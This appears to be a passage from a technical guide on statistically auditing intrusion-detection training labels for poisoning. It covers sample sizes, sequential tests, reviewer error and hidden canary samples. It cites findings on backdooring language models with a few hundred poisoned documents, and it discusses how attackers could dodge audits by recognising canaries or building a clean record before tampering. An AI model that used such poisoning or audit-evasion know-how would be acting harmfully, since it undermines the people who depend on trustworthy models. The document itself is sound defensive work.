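The size of the training set does matter if the attacker needs a fixed number of altered examples rather than a fixed share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this for backdoors planted in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training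 text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The experiments used text, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to network flows. But if a fixed number of altered labels is enough for a given attack, the sample has to grow in proportion to the training set. If 1,000 labels were altered among 10,000,000 flows instead of 1,000,000, the auditor would have to check about 29,900 to find at least one of them.

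### Choosing the rate to look for

Aslam and colleagues design the sample to catch the smallest amount of tampering that would achieve the attacker's goal, since a careful attacker does no more than necessary. In an election, the margin of victory shows roughly how many precincts someone would have to falsify. An intrusion detection model has no such figure, so the auditor has to rely on experiments.

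Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a small quantum classifier on 2,000 flows from CICIDS2017, 1,134 of them from a denial-of-service attack. When they relabelled 5% or 10% of the attack flows as benign, the model still detected every attack in the test set. When they relabelled 15%, or 170 flows, it missed 38.7% of the test attacks. All five training runs at that rate had the same accuracy to within about a percentage point, so bad luck in one run can't explain the drop.

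*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 labels (0.5% of the training set) from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The two results are similar when the poisoned labels are counted as a share of their class. Trucks made up only about 3% of the sound recordings, so the 48 labels were roughly a sixth of all truck labels. Ajmal and colleagues saw damage when a similar share of the attack labels was poisoned, which was 8.5% of all labels in their data. For a rare class, the poisoning rate within the class is probably a better guide to the harm than the overall rate. But two experiments can't establish a safe level, and *Poisoned Acoustics* tested no rate below 0.5%.

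Backdoors can need far less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a flow-based model by poisoning 0.001% of its training data. Random label checks are very unlikely to catch an attack that small.

### Sampling flows that are known to be attacks

The rule of 3/p also means that an audit can check fewer labels if it draws them from a smaller group that still contains the altered ones. The running example allows three choices.

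| Group sampled | Flows in the group | Altered labels | Poisoning rate in the group | Flows for 95% detection | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flows | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,990 | 997 |
| Flows labelled benign | 991,000 | 1,000 | 0.101% | about 2,970 | about 990 |
| Flows that really were attacks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 10 |

Leaving out the flows labelled as attacks barely reduces the number of labels to check, because so few flows have that label. Sampling only real attacks reduces the number by a factor of about 100, because the same 1,000 altered labels are then among 10,000 flows instead of a million.

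The recorded labels can't show which flows belong in that last group, because none of the altered flows are among the 9,000 still labelled as attacks.

The auditor needs a list of attacks from another source, such as the SSH server's log, the notes of a team hired to test the company's defences, or canary samples. A program can then check the label of every flow on the list, and reviewers spend their time making sure the list is right.

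A clean result covers only the kinds of attack on the list. If the list comes from the SSH log and the attacker has relabelled attacks on a web server, all the SSH labels will match. The figure of 29 checks assumes a random draw from all 10,000 attacks, and an organisation rarely has a complete list of its attacks.

An attacker who only flips labels leaves each flow's ports, addresses and timings unchanged, so the auditor can use these to divide the flows into groups (strata) and sample each group separately. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, notes that sampling this way gives a more precise estimate when the members of each group are similar and the groups differ from one another.

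Suppose 20,000 flows labelled benign went to the SSH port, and 400 of the altered labels are among them. The rate in that group is 2%, so 149 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label. The auditor should still sample the remaining traffic, since the attacker may have picked a different service.

### Checking ten suppliers separately

Flows can also be grouped by supplier. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 100,000 of the million flows, and one has altered 1% of its labels. That again makes 1,000 altered labels, or 0.1% of the total. A pooled sample needs 2,990 flows for a 95% chance of catching the dishonest supplier. Checking 299 flows from each supplier takes the same total and gives the same chance.

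If the auditor samples each supplier separately, a mismatch shows which supplier it came from. A pooled sample can also show this if each record names its supplier, but the number of checks per supplier is then left to chance. The difference is small with ten suppliers of equal size, but serious when one is much smaller than the others. A supplier with only 10,000 of the million flows would get about 30 checks in the pooled sample, and if it had altered 1% of its labels, the auditor would have a 26% chance of noticing. With 299 checks for that supplier alone, the chance is over 95%.

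A small, dishonest supplier that provides most of the examples of one type of attack could spoil most of the labels for that type while altering only a small fraction of all labels. *BRFID* simulates joint training in which each type of attack has a main participant that receives 60% of its flows, with the other 40% shared.

Some audit rules require at least one check in every group. Aslam and colleagues discuss a US bill that would have required auditing at least one precinct in each county. Here, checking one flow per supplier would have only a 1% chance of exposing a supplier that altered 1% of its labels.

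The 95% chance of detection applies to each supplier separately. If all ten suppliers had each altered 1% of their labels, the auditor would almost certainly catch some of them but would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the auditor would have to check about 525 flows from each.

### Missed errors and flows drawn in batches

The sample sizes also assume that reviewers recognise every altered label they see. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from a US national laboratory on searching buildings for contamination, lists this among its conditions, which allow no false positives or false negatives.

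If reviewers catch only a share s of the altered labels they check, the auditor can replace p with p × s in the formula. Inspectors in an image test by Zeng and colleagues caught 91.67% of flipped labels. At that rate, detecting a poisoning rate of 1% takes 326 flows instead of 299. If reviewers caught 80%, it would take 373. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, which applies the method to infected salamanders, gives a version of the formula that also accounts for false alarms.

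Drawing flows in batches does more damage, because flows from the same hour tend to resemble one another. Checking many flows from each of a few randomly chosen hours leaves reviewers with fewer logs and captures to open, but the standard formulas then give samples that are too small. Stevenson warns of the same problem with animals from one herd.

In an extreme case, the million flows cover 1,000 hours with 1,000 flows each, and all the altered labels fall in a single hour, perhaps because somebody shifted a start time in an attack log. An auditor who checks 100 flows from each of 30 randomly chosen hours has only a 3% chance of including that hour. Checking 3,000 flows drawn at random from the whole set would find an altered label 95% of the time.

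### What a clean result proves

Suppose the reviewers check 299 flows and every label matches. If 1% or more of the labels in the group had been wrong, a result this clean would have had a probability below 5%. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the poisoning rate is below 1%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general upper bound for trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

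upper bound = 1 − (miss probability)^(1/n)

If 1,000 checked labels all match, the upper bound on the poisoning rate at 95% confidence is 0.3%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects. Similarly, a small check that finds no altered labels doesn't show that there are none. In the running example, where the attacker has altered 1,000 labels, a random check of 299 flows finds none of them 74% of the time.

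The bound also has to cover the right group of labels. An error rate just under 1% of all labels could still mean almost 10,000 altered labels, nearly as many as there are attacks in the training set. Reviewers could therefore find no mismatch in 299 flows even though somebody had relabelled most of the attacks. If 29 flows drawn at random from the real attacks all have the right label, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the attack labels are wrong. This result is more useful for a model that has to detect attacks, and it takes about a tenth as many checks.

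Unresolved flows don't count as matches, so if reviewers could resolve only 290 of the 299, the auditor can't claim the 1% bound for the whole group.

The probability that the labels are clean depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the check, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose an auditor thinks that either nobody has altered the labels or an attacker has altered exactly 1% of them. If the two seemed equally likely initially, 299 matching labels reduce the probability of an attack from 50% to about 5%. If a break-in had already made the auditor 90% sure of an attack, the same result reduces the probability to about 31%.

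Prior knowledge can also justify a smaller sample. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, observes that clients often balk when auditors ask for about 300 checks. It proposes using what the auditors already know about the inventory, since they usually expect to find it in order.

The effect can be large. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a hypothetical new drug that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The Rule of Three puts the risk below 1.8%. Adding the assumption that the drug is probably about as safe as an older one lowers that bound to 0.11%.

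The advice to use all the available information is good when the information is sound. In a poisoning audit, it is harder to defend presuming that a supplier is innocent, particularly if a suspicious event prompted the audit. A dishonest supplier could also deliver clean labels for a year so that auditors check smaller samples, and then start altering the labels. An auditor who relies on a supplier's good record should also report the bound on the poisoning rate calculated without it.

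## Sample size when some labels are wrong anyway

The sample sizes so far assume that every label was right before the attack. If ordinary mistakes had already made 5,000 labels in the running example (0.5%) wrong, the attacker's 1,000 changes would raise the share of wrong labels to 0.6%.

A random sample of 1,000 flows would contain about five mismatches without the attack and six with it. The chance of at least one mismatch is over 99% in both cases, so an auditor who raised the alarm at the first mismatch would do so in almost every audit. The auditor has to find out whether more labels are wrong than usual.

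### Testing for a raised error rate

Let p0 be the ordinary error rate and p1 the higher rate that the auditor wants to detect. The auditor checks n flows and raises the alarm if the number of mismatches reaches a threshold. The test is one-sided, because only an increase matters. It can go wrong by raising a false alarm at rate p0 (probability α) or by missing an attack at rate p1 (probability β). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of checks:

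n = ((z_α × √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0))²

For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645. The threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the count the auditor expects without an attack, and 1.645 standard deviations below the count expected with one. The formula gives the smallest sample that meets both conditions.

An auditor must check about 2,610 flows to tell a 2% mismatch rate from a 3% rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the higher rate. The auditor expects 52 mismatches at the lower rate and 78 at the higher one, and raises the alarm at 64. At 20 minutes per flow, the checks take 870 hours.

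Telling a mismatch rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6%, as in the running example, takes about 59,000 checks. The expected number of mismatches is 295 at the lower rate and 354 at the higher, and the alarm threshold is 324. The review would take one person nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work. An optional correction for mismatches being whole numbers would add another 1,000 checks.

The required sample grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the poisoning rate, if there are no ordinary errors, but roughly with 1/p² if there are and p is small compared with their rate. This is because the number of extra mismatches rises in proportion to n, the number of labels checked, while the random variation in ordinary mismatches rises with the square root of n. A poisoning rate ten times lower therefore takes about a hundred times as many checks to detect.

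| Poisoning rate | Checks if no label was wrong before | Checks if 0.5% were wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 59,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 5,400,000 |

The last figure is larger than the whole training set, and even a perfect review of all million flows wouldn't establish whether 100 labels had been altered. If ordinary errors occur independently, their number will typically vary by about 70 either side of 5,000, so an extra 100 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

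The formula also treats the ordinary error rate as known. If the auditor has to estimate it from an older, clean set of flows, distinguishing 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 118,000 checks in that set and another 118,000 in the set being audited. Few organisations measure error rates close to that precisely. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the surveyed publications that used human-made labels reported an error rate, and the median check covered 200 items. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check of 200 flows has a 37% chance of finding no wrong labels.

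Ordinary errors increase the required sample much less when the auditor can sample where the altered labels are concentrated. Suppose the auditor has an independent list of the 10,000 real attacks, and 2% of them already had wrong labels. The attacker's changes raise that share to 12%. An exact calculation gives a sample of 63 flows, with an alarm at four mismatches. That is about twice the 29 checks needed without ordinary errors, but only 21 hours of work.

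### Comparing with the first recorded label

The auditor can also exclude ordinary errors by comparing the current labels with the vendor's first record instead of the reviewers' verdicts. If a vendor wrongly labelled a flow "benign" and nobody has changed the label since, it disagrees with the reviewers' verdict but matches the first record. Without tampering, this comparison gives no mismatches, whatever the ordinary error rate, so a single mismatch again proves a change. In the running example, the required sample falls from 59,000 flows to 2,990.

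Sampling is useful when the original labels aren't all in one protected file and somebody has to look up each one, for example in a supplier's archive or analysts' old tickets.

Election auditors face the same choice. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) compares ways of checking a reported result against paper ballots. In a polling audit, officials read random ballots and see whether the votes support the reported winner. In a comparison audit, they check each sampled ballot against the voting machine's record of it. Halving the winner's margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots officials must examine in a polling audit but only doubles it in a comparison audit.

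The comparison works only if each ballot has its own record. Fuller and colleagues show that when several ballots share an identifier, they can all match a single record, so other records can describe ballots that don't exist. A label audit has a similar weakness. An attacker could give a relabelled attack the identifier of a harmless flow, and the lookup would return "benign". Before sampling, a program should check the training file for repeated identifiers, and each first record should include the flow's features as well as its label.

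The sample is smaller, but the auditor can no longer check whether the first label was right and still has to separate honest corrections from tampering.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

When the auditor does need verdicts on the traffic itself, the reviewers' own errors enter the count. Reviewers can pass a wrong label or flag a right one. Let se (sensitivity) be the share of wrong labels that they catch, and sp (specificity) the share of right labels that they confirm. If a share p of the labels is wrong, reviewers correctly flag se × p of the flows and mistakenly flag (1 − sp) × (1 − p). The mismatch rate that the auditor observes is the sum:

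r = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

p = (r + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies this correction to an automatic search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. In a validation set, the classifier caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and correctly cleared 94.2% of the sound ones. It flagged 26.1% of the add-ons in the search, and the corrected estimate of the share with flaws is 26.5%. The two figures are close because flaws were common enough for the missed flaws to nearly offset the false alarms.

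The false flags would not cancel in the running example. A reviewer with the same error rates would report mismatches for 6.18% of flows without the attack and 6.26% with it, and nearly all of these reports would be false. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the constant part of the false flags, but it also shrinks the true difference, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows. The false flags still vary randomly, so the auditor needs over a million checks to detect the difference.

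Human analysts can do worse than that classifier. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) cites operational data in which experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those analysts work under time pressure on alerts that already look suspicious, so a careful audit of random flows should produce fewer false flags. But the engineers who labelled the benchmark's cases agreed on only 94.2% of verdicts. When two engineers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate was at least 2.9%.

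AI reviewers could make it practical to check large samples, if they are accurate enough. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks. Their own design, AIDA, uses separate agents to propose, challenge and decide each verdict. It missed 3.1% of the attacks and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, or 1.2%.

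The table applies these error rates to the running example, using the midpoints of the ranges for analysts.

| Reviewer | Wrong labels caught | Right labels flagged | Mismatch rate without and with the attack | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 0.50% and 0.60% | 59,000 |
| Careful reviewer (assumed) | 95% | 1% | 1.47% and 1.56% | 183,000 |
| AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 1.65% and 1.75% | about 200,000 |
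| Classifier in *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 82.5% | 5.8% | 6.18% and 6.26% | about 1,070,000 |
| Analysts under time pressure | 87.5% | 25% | 25.3% and 25.4% | about 5,200,000 |

False flags are the main reason the audit needs so many reviews, so reviewing every flagged flow a second time greatly reduces the total. Suppose a label counts as wrong only when two careful reviewers from the table both reject it. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 90% of wrong labels and flag only 0.01% of right ones. The audit then needs about 67,000 first reviews and 1,000 second reviews, instead of 183,000. Reviewers who rely on the same logs will share some mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller.

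Tsegai and colleagues also found that when an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. In a label audit, a reviewer who treats missing logs as evidence of harmless traffic will confirm the labels that an attacker has changed to "benign".

### How well the auditor knows the reviewers

The correction depends on the reviewers' error rates, which the auditor has to measure on flows with known answers. Small tests can't measure these rates precisely enough. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the AI model GPT-5 cleared all 30 benign alerts from CICIDS2017, but a reviewer who wrongly flagged 9.5% of benign alerts would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. Even 1,000 correct answers in a row would not rule out a false-flag rate of 0.3%, three times the poisoning rate in the running example.

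In a COVID-19 survey of Santa Clara County, California, about 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test had given false positives in about 0.5% of people known to be uninfected. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for the uncertainty in that second figure and found that the most plausible infection rates fell in two regions, one of them at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also could not exclude zero on the statistical evidence alone, although it considered zero implausible for so large a county. Similarly, if reviewers wrongly dispute about 0.5% of correct labels and that rate is equally uncertain, an auditor who finds 1.5% mismatches can't be sure that any label is wrong.

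The estimator returns a negative number whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Finding zero mismatches can be just as uninformative if the reviewers miss most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of known error patterns and reported no errors in one batch. Without independent human checks, nobody could tell from that result how many errors the batch contained.

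The corrected estimate should therefore come with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) computes one by redrawing the sample and both error rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. This still assumes that the reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in the test and in the real task. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) cites research in which people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common. Reviewers who did well on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong labels may therefore miss more in an audit where only one label in 200 is wrong. Slipping a few known errors into the normal review queue gives a more realistic measurement of how often reviewers miss them.

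### False alarms over a year of audits

A 5% risk of a false alarm may be acceptable for one audit, but the risk grows with repeated audits. If an organisation runs an independent test every month and the labels don't change, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, each test's false-alarm rate can be at most 0.43%. Distinguishing a 2% label error rate from 3% then takes about 4,200 checks a month instead of 2,610.

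Testing a growing sample repeatedly causes the same problem. An auditor might test after 500 flows, find nothing, check 500 more and test again. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated this with tosses of a fair coin, running an ordinary 5% test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests wrongly indicated that the coin was unfair in 16.5% of runs.

### Wald's sequential test

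A sequential test lets the auditor look after every flow and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known one. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher error rate explains the results than the ordinary rate does. The ratio starts at 1, and *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of teaching notes, gives the update for yes-or-no data:

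- after a mismatch, multiply the ratio by p1/p0;
- after a match, multiply it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0);
- if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and raise the alarm;
- if it falls to β/(1 − α), stop and accept the labels;
- otherwise, check another flow.

When the test compares a 2% mismatch rate with a 3% rate, each mismatch multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5 and each match multiplies it by about 0.99, so it takes about 40 matches to offset one mismatch. With both error risks set at 5%, the test raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts the labels if it falls to 1/19. If there are no mismatches, it accepts the labels after 288 matches.

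According to formulas in Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, the test needs an average of about 1,360 checks when nobody has tampered with the labels and about 1,200 when the error rate has risen to 3%, compared with 2,610 for the fixed sample. In the running example, the average falls from 59,000 to just under 30,000 checks, which is still far too many for most organisations.

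A sequential audit can need many more checks than the average, particularly if the true error rate lies between p0 and p1. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, tried sequential checks on two text datasets with known error rates, treating 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. For the dataset with 6.42% errors, the sequential test needed 92 checks on average and a fixed sample needed 585. For the dataset with 2.01% errors, which is between the two rates, the sequential test needed 627 on average and a fixed sample 682. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping the sequential test if it reaches the fixed sample size, then using the fixed sample's threshold to decide.

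Wald's thresholds are also slightly too generous because they assume that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, when it usually jumps past. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that many software packages use these thresholds even though they don't guarantee both error rates. Thresholds of 1/α and β guarantee both. Here that means using 20 and 1/20 instead of 19 and 1/19, which requires a few dozen extra checks. The difference is larger when the auditor accepts a higher risk of missing an attack. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a paper on online experiments, the usual alarm threshold with a 20% miss risk guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 6.25%, rather than 5%.

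### Monitoring without an end date

If the error rate is no higher than p0, the chance that the ratio ever reaches the threshold of 1/α = 20 is at most 5%, however many flows the auditor checks (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore drop the all-clear threshold and carry the ratio over from month to month, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

A simple running ratio reacts slowly to a late attack, though. If reviewers check 1,000 fresh flows a month and the error rate stays at 2% for a year, the ratio will fall below one ten-billionth. If an attacker then raises the rate to 3%, the ratio will take almost another year to reach 20. The auditor can avoid this delay by starting a new ratio every month while the old ones continue. With 12 starts in a year, each ratio has to reach 240 instead of 20 to keep the total risk at 5%. A ratio that starts when the attack does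 will reach 240 after about 2,500 checks, or two and a half months.

Recent work treats such tests as bets. A fictional gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the error rate were p0. If the rate is p0, the gambler is unlikely ever to reach 20 units, so reaching 20 is grounds for an alarm. Wald's ratio is the fortune of a gambler who always bets as if the rate were p1. An auditor rarely knows how many labels an attacker would change, so it helps that a gambler can instead adjust the bets to the results so far. In the coin simulation in *Bayes with No Shame*, such an adaptive test raised a false alarm in only 3.1% of runs.

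Most label audits also have a deadline, because the model must be retrained on a set date and reviewers can check only a limited number of flows before then. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) points out that tests that allow for endless checking waste some of their power when there is a deadline. It proposes a test that predicts the decision a fixed-size test would reach at the end, and that lets reviewers look at the result after every observation. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) adapts the gambler's bets to the number of observations left, and *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) lets the bets depend on both the time and the gambler's current fortune.

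The simplest way to stop the fixed test of 2,610 flows early is to raise the alarm as soon as the 64th mismatch appears, since no later result could reverse the decision. Coad shows that this leaves the test's false-alarm and missed-alarm rates unchanged. If 3% of labels are wrong, the 64th mismatch comes after about 2,130 checks on average. But the share of mismatches at that point is a biased estimate of the label error rate, so an auditor who also wants to know how many labels are wrong should finish the sample.

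## Planting canary samples and keeping them hidden

Checking flows that really were attacks takes only 29 labels in the running example, but the auditor needs a list of such flows that doesn't depend on the suspect labels. Planting canary samples creates that list. The auditor stages some attacks and some harmless connections, so they know what each flow was, and later checks how each one was labeled.

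The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate or replay benign and attack traffic, and write down the correct label for each flow.
2. Insert the flows among ordinary traffic, ahead of the stage under test.
3. Keep the list of canaries secret from everyone who can assign or edit labels.
4. Read the labels back from the file that the training program is about to use.
5. Remove the canaries from that file or leave them in, and start training.

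In step 4, the auditor should look up the canaries in a private copy of the whole file, as with the reference subset. The canary list should include each flow's features as well as its identifier, in case a script renumbers the rows. A missing canary doesn't count as intact, because a filter may have dropped it or somebody may have deleted it.

A short search of papers and the web turned up no field trial of label canaries in intrusion detection. The nearest recent work, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), deliberately mislabels a few training examples, checks whether the trained model repeats the wrong labels, and then tests whether small changes to the input can reverse those answers. This measures how well a model resists manipulated inputs and does not show whether anyone has tampered with its labels. The evidence on how well label canaries would work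 therefore comes from other fields, mainly file storage, crowdsourcing and synthetic traffic.

### Before the label source or after it

Suppose the auditor plants a canary by guessing passwords on the company's own SSH server from a rented outside machine. The vendor's detector labels the flow, and the label passes through the label store and the assembly script into the training file. If the label in the file is "benign", one of these steps introduced an error. The auditor could instead write a record labeled "attack" directly into the label store, but that canary would bypass the detector and test only the store and the assembly script.

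| Where the canary goes in | What it tests | What a wrong label can mean |
|---|---|---|
| On the network, before labelling | Label source, transfer, store and assembly script | An ordinary mistake by the source, a dishonest source, or a later change |
| In the label store | Store and assembly script | A change by an attacker, a mistaken edit, or a software fault |

Using both kinds of canary helps locate a problem. If canaries from the network come back wrong while those in the store stay intact, the problem probably occurs before samples reach the store.

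A canary planted in the store starts with the right label, so a single mismatch proves that something changed it. A canary sent over the network gets its label from the source, so a mismatch may be an ordinary labeling mistake. If the source normally mislabels 2% of attacks, the auditor needs 63 attack canaries and an alarm threshold of four mismatches, the same as for any independent list of attacks.

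An organisation that controls its own label store has little reason to plant canaries there, because a hash comparison checks every label. Canaries are more useful when a supplier keeps the records and won't hand over signed originals.

Even canaries on the network can miss an attacker who deceives the label source only about particular samples. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes such an attack on Android malware detectors. The attacker adds a known malicious signature to a harmless app and uploads it to an antivirus scanning service such as VirusTotal. The service labels the app malicious, and anyone who downloads the app for training gets the wrong label. Canaries without such a signature would still get correct labels. To expose the attack, the auditor would have to suspect it beforehand and plant harmless samples that carry a malicious signature.

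### Staging traffic with a known label

The auditor knows when each staged attack ran and can use the time to find its flows. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes this method for datasets with injected attacks. The auditor should also confirm that each attack worked as planned. If the server refused the connection, the flow may be almost empty, which would make its correct label debatable.

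An auditor can also add attacks to recorded traffic instead of running them on the live network. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2019) presents ID2T, a tool that measures properties of the recorded traffic, generates attack packets with similar properties, and merges them into the recording. It lists the name, start and end of each attack in a separate file. The method suits network scans and most attempts to exploit a software flaw. It only approximates most denial-of-service and botnet attacks, because these change how the rest of the network behaves.

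Injected attacks do no damage because they never reach a real machine. But they also don't appear in the supposed target's logs, so an attacker who can read those logs could look for canaries by checking which attacks left no trace. Attacks against a real server leave the right traces, but they take more work and carry some risk.

For benign canaries, it is safer to script harmless connections than to copy connections from an old capture, which may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. ID2T does not label those attacks, because it labels only the ones it injects.

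Canaries are an inefficient way to detect an attacker who relabels benign flows as attacks. If someone did this to 1,000 of the 990,000 benign flows in the running example, the auditor would need almost 3,000 benign canaries for a 95% chance of noticing. The altered flows would then make up 9% of the 11,000 flows labelled "attack", so reviewing a random 32 of the 11,000 would give the same chance. Most of the canaries should therefore be attacks.

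### Sentinels in stored files

The closest precedent in cryptography is another method for checking that an outside company still has all of a customer's file. Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, propose hiding secret check blocks, called sentinels, in the file. Before uploading it, the customer's software

- adds an error-correcting code, which is redundant data from which it can later repair limited damage;
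- encrypts every block;
- appends the sentinels, which have random values;
- shuffles all the blocks into a secret order.

To check the file, the customer names the positions of some sentinels, and the company has to return their values. The encrypted data looks as random as the sentinels, so the company can't damage the data while avoiding the sentinels. If it corrupts a fifth of the file, it will corrupt about a fifth of the sentinels too.

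In Juels and Kaliski's example, the error-correcting code enlarges a 2-gigabyte file by about 14%, and adding a million sentinels brings the total increase to about 15%. Each check uses 1,000 new sentinels, because the company learns their positions when the customer asks for them. A million sentinels therefore allow one check a day for almost three years. If the company has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, each check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting it, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is less than one in a million. The simple detection formula would give 99.3% for a single check, but the 71.3% figure allows for a company that sometimes returns damaged blocks correctly.

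Sentinels often miss very small amounts of damage, but the error-correcting code can repair it. Even if 0.5% of the blocks are corrupted, the chance that the customer can't recover the file is below 1 in 200,000.

A label audit can't use encryption to hide its canaries, because analysts, detectors and the training program all have to read the flows, and an attacker with the same access can read them too. The canaries have to look like real traffic instead. An error-correcting code also can't restore a label that was wrong when its source assigned it, so if the canaries miss a few altered labels, the model will train on them.

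Juels and Kaliski also describe a version without separate sentinels, which needs far fewer extra blocks. For each future check, the customer picks ordinary data blocks at random before the upload, computes a short code from them with a secret key, and stores the code with the file. Later the customer asks for those blocks and the code. An auditor could do something similar for labels by secretly copying the first recorded labels of some ordinary flows. Nobody could tell these flows from the rest, since they are real, but an auditor who can copy some of the first labels can usually copy all of them.

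They also warn that if the customer changes a few data blocks, the company learns that those blocks aren't sentinels and can damage them without being noticed. The same problem could arise in a label store where analysts add comments, correct labels and link flows to incidents. If no canary ever has such a history, an attacker can safely alter the flows that do.

### When the attacker recognises some canaries

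Every calculation with canaries assumes that the attacker alters them as often as comparable flows. In the running example, the attacker has relabelled 10% of the attack flows. If the attacker relabels attack canaries at the same rate, planting 29 of them gives a 95% chance that at least one comes back labelled "benign".

If the attacker recognises a fraction q of the canaries and leaves them alone, m canaries are only as effective as m(1 − q) unrecognised ones. To keep the 95% chance, the auditor needs 29/(1 − q) canaries instead of 29.

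| Share of canaries recognised | Attack canaries needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 25% | 39 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 75% | 116 |
| 90% | 290 |

If the attacker recognises all the canary samples, the audit gives a clean result no matter how many were planted or what has happened to the other labels.

Canaries can still take much less time than random checks. If we assume for the running example that staging one canary takes an hour, 58 canaries take 58 hours, while reviewing 2,990 random flows takes 997 hours.

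The adjustment gives too few canaries when the label source also makes ordinary mistakes, because recognised canaries still add some of those mistakes to the count. With a 2% ordinary error rate and half the canaries recognised, the auditor would have to distinguish a mismatch rate of 2% from one of 7%. That takes about 185 canaries, more than the 126 obtained by doubling the sample of 63.

### What gives canaries away

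Staged attacks often differ from real traffic in ways unrelated to the attack. A well-known case is a 1999 test dataset that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated for the US defence research agency DARPA. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) tested a deliberately crude detector on it. The detector checked one byte of each packet that opened an incoming connection and raised an alarm if that value had not appeared in training. Using only the third byte of the source address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as well as the best systems in the original evaluation.

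It could do this because the simulated background traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, while a real university server had connections from 24,924. When Mahoney and Chan mixed that server's traffic into the simulation, the same byte exposed no attacks.

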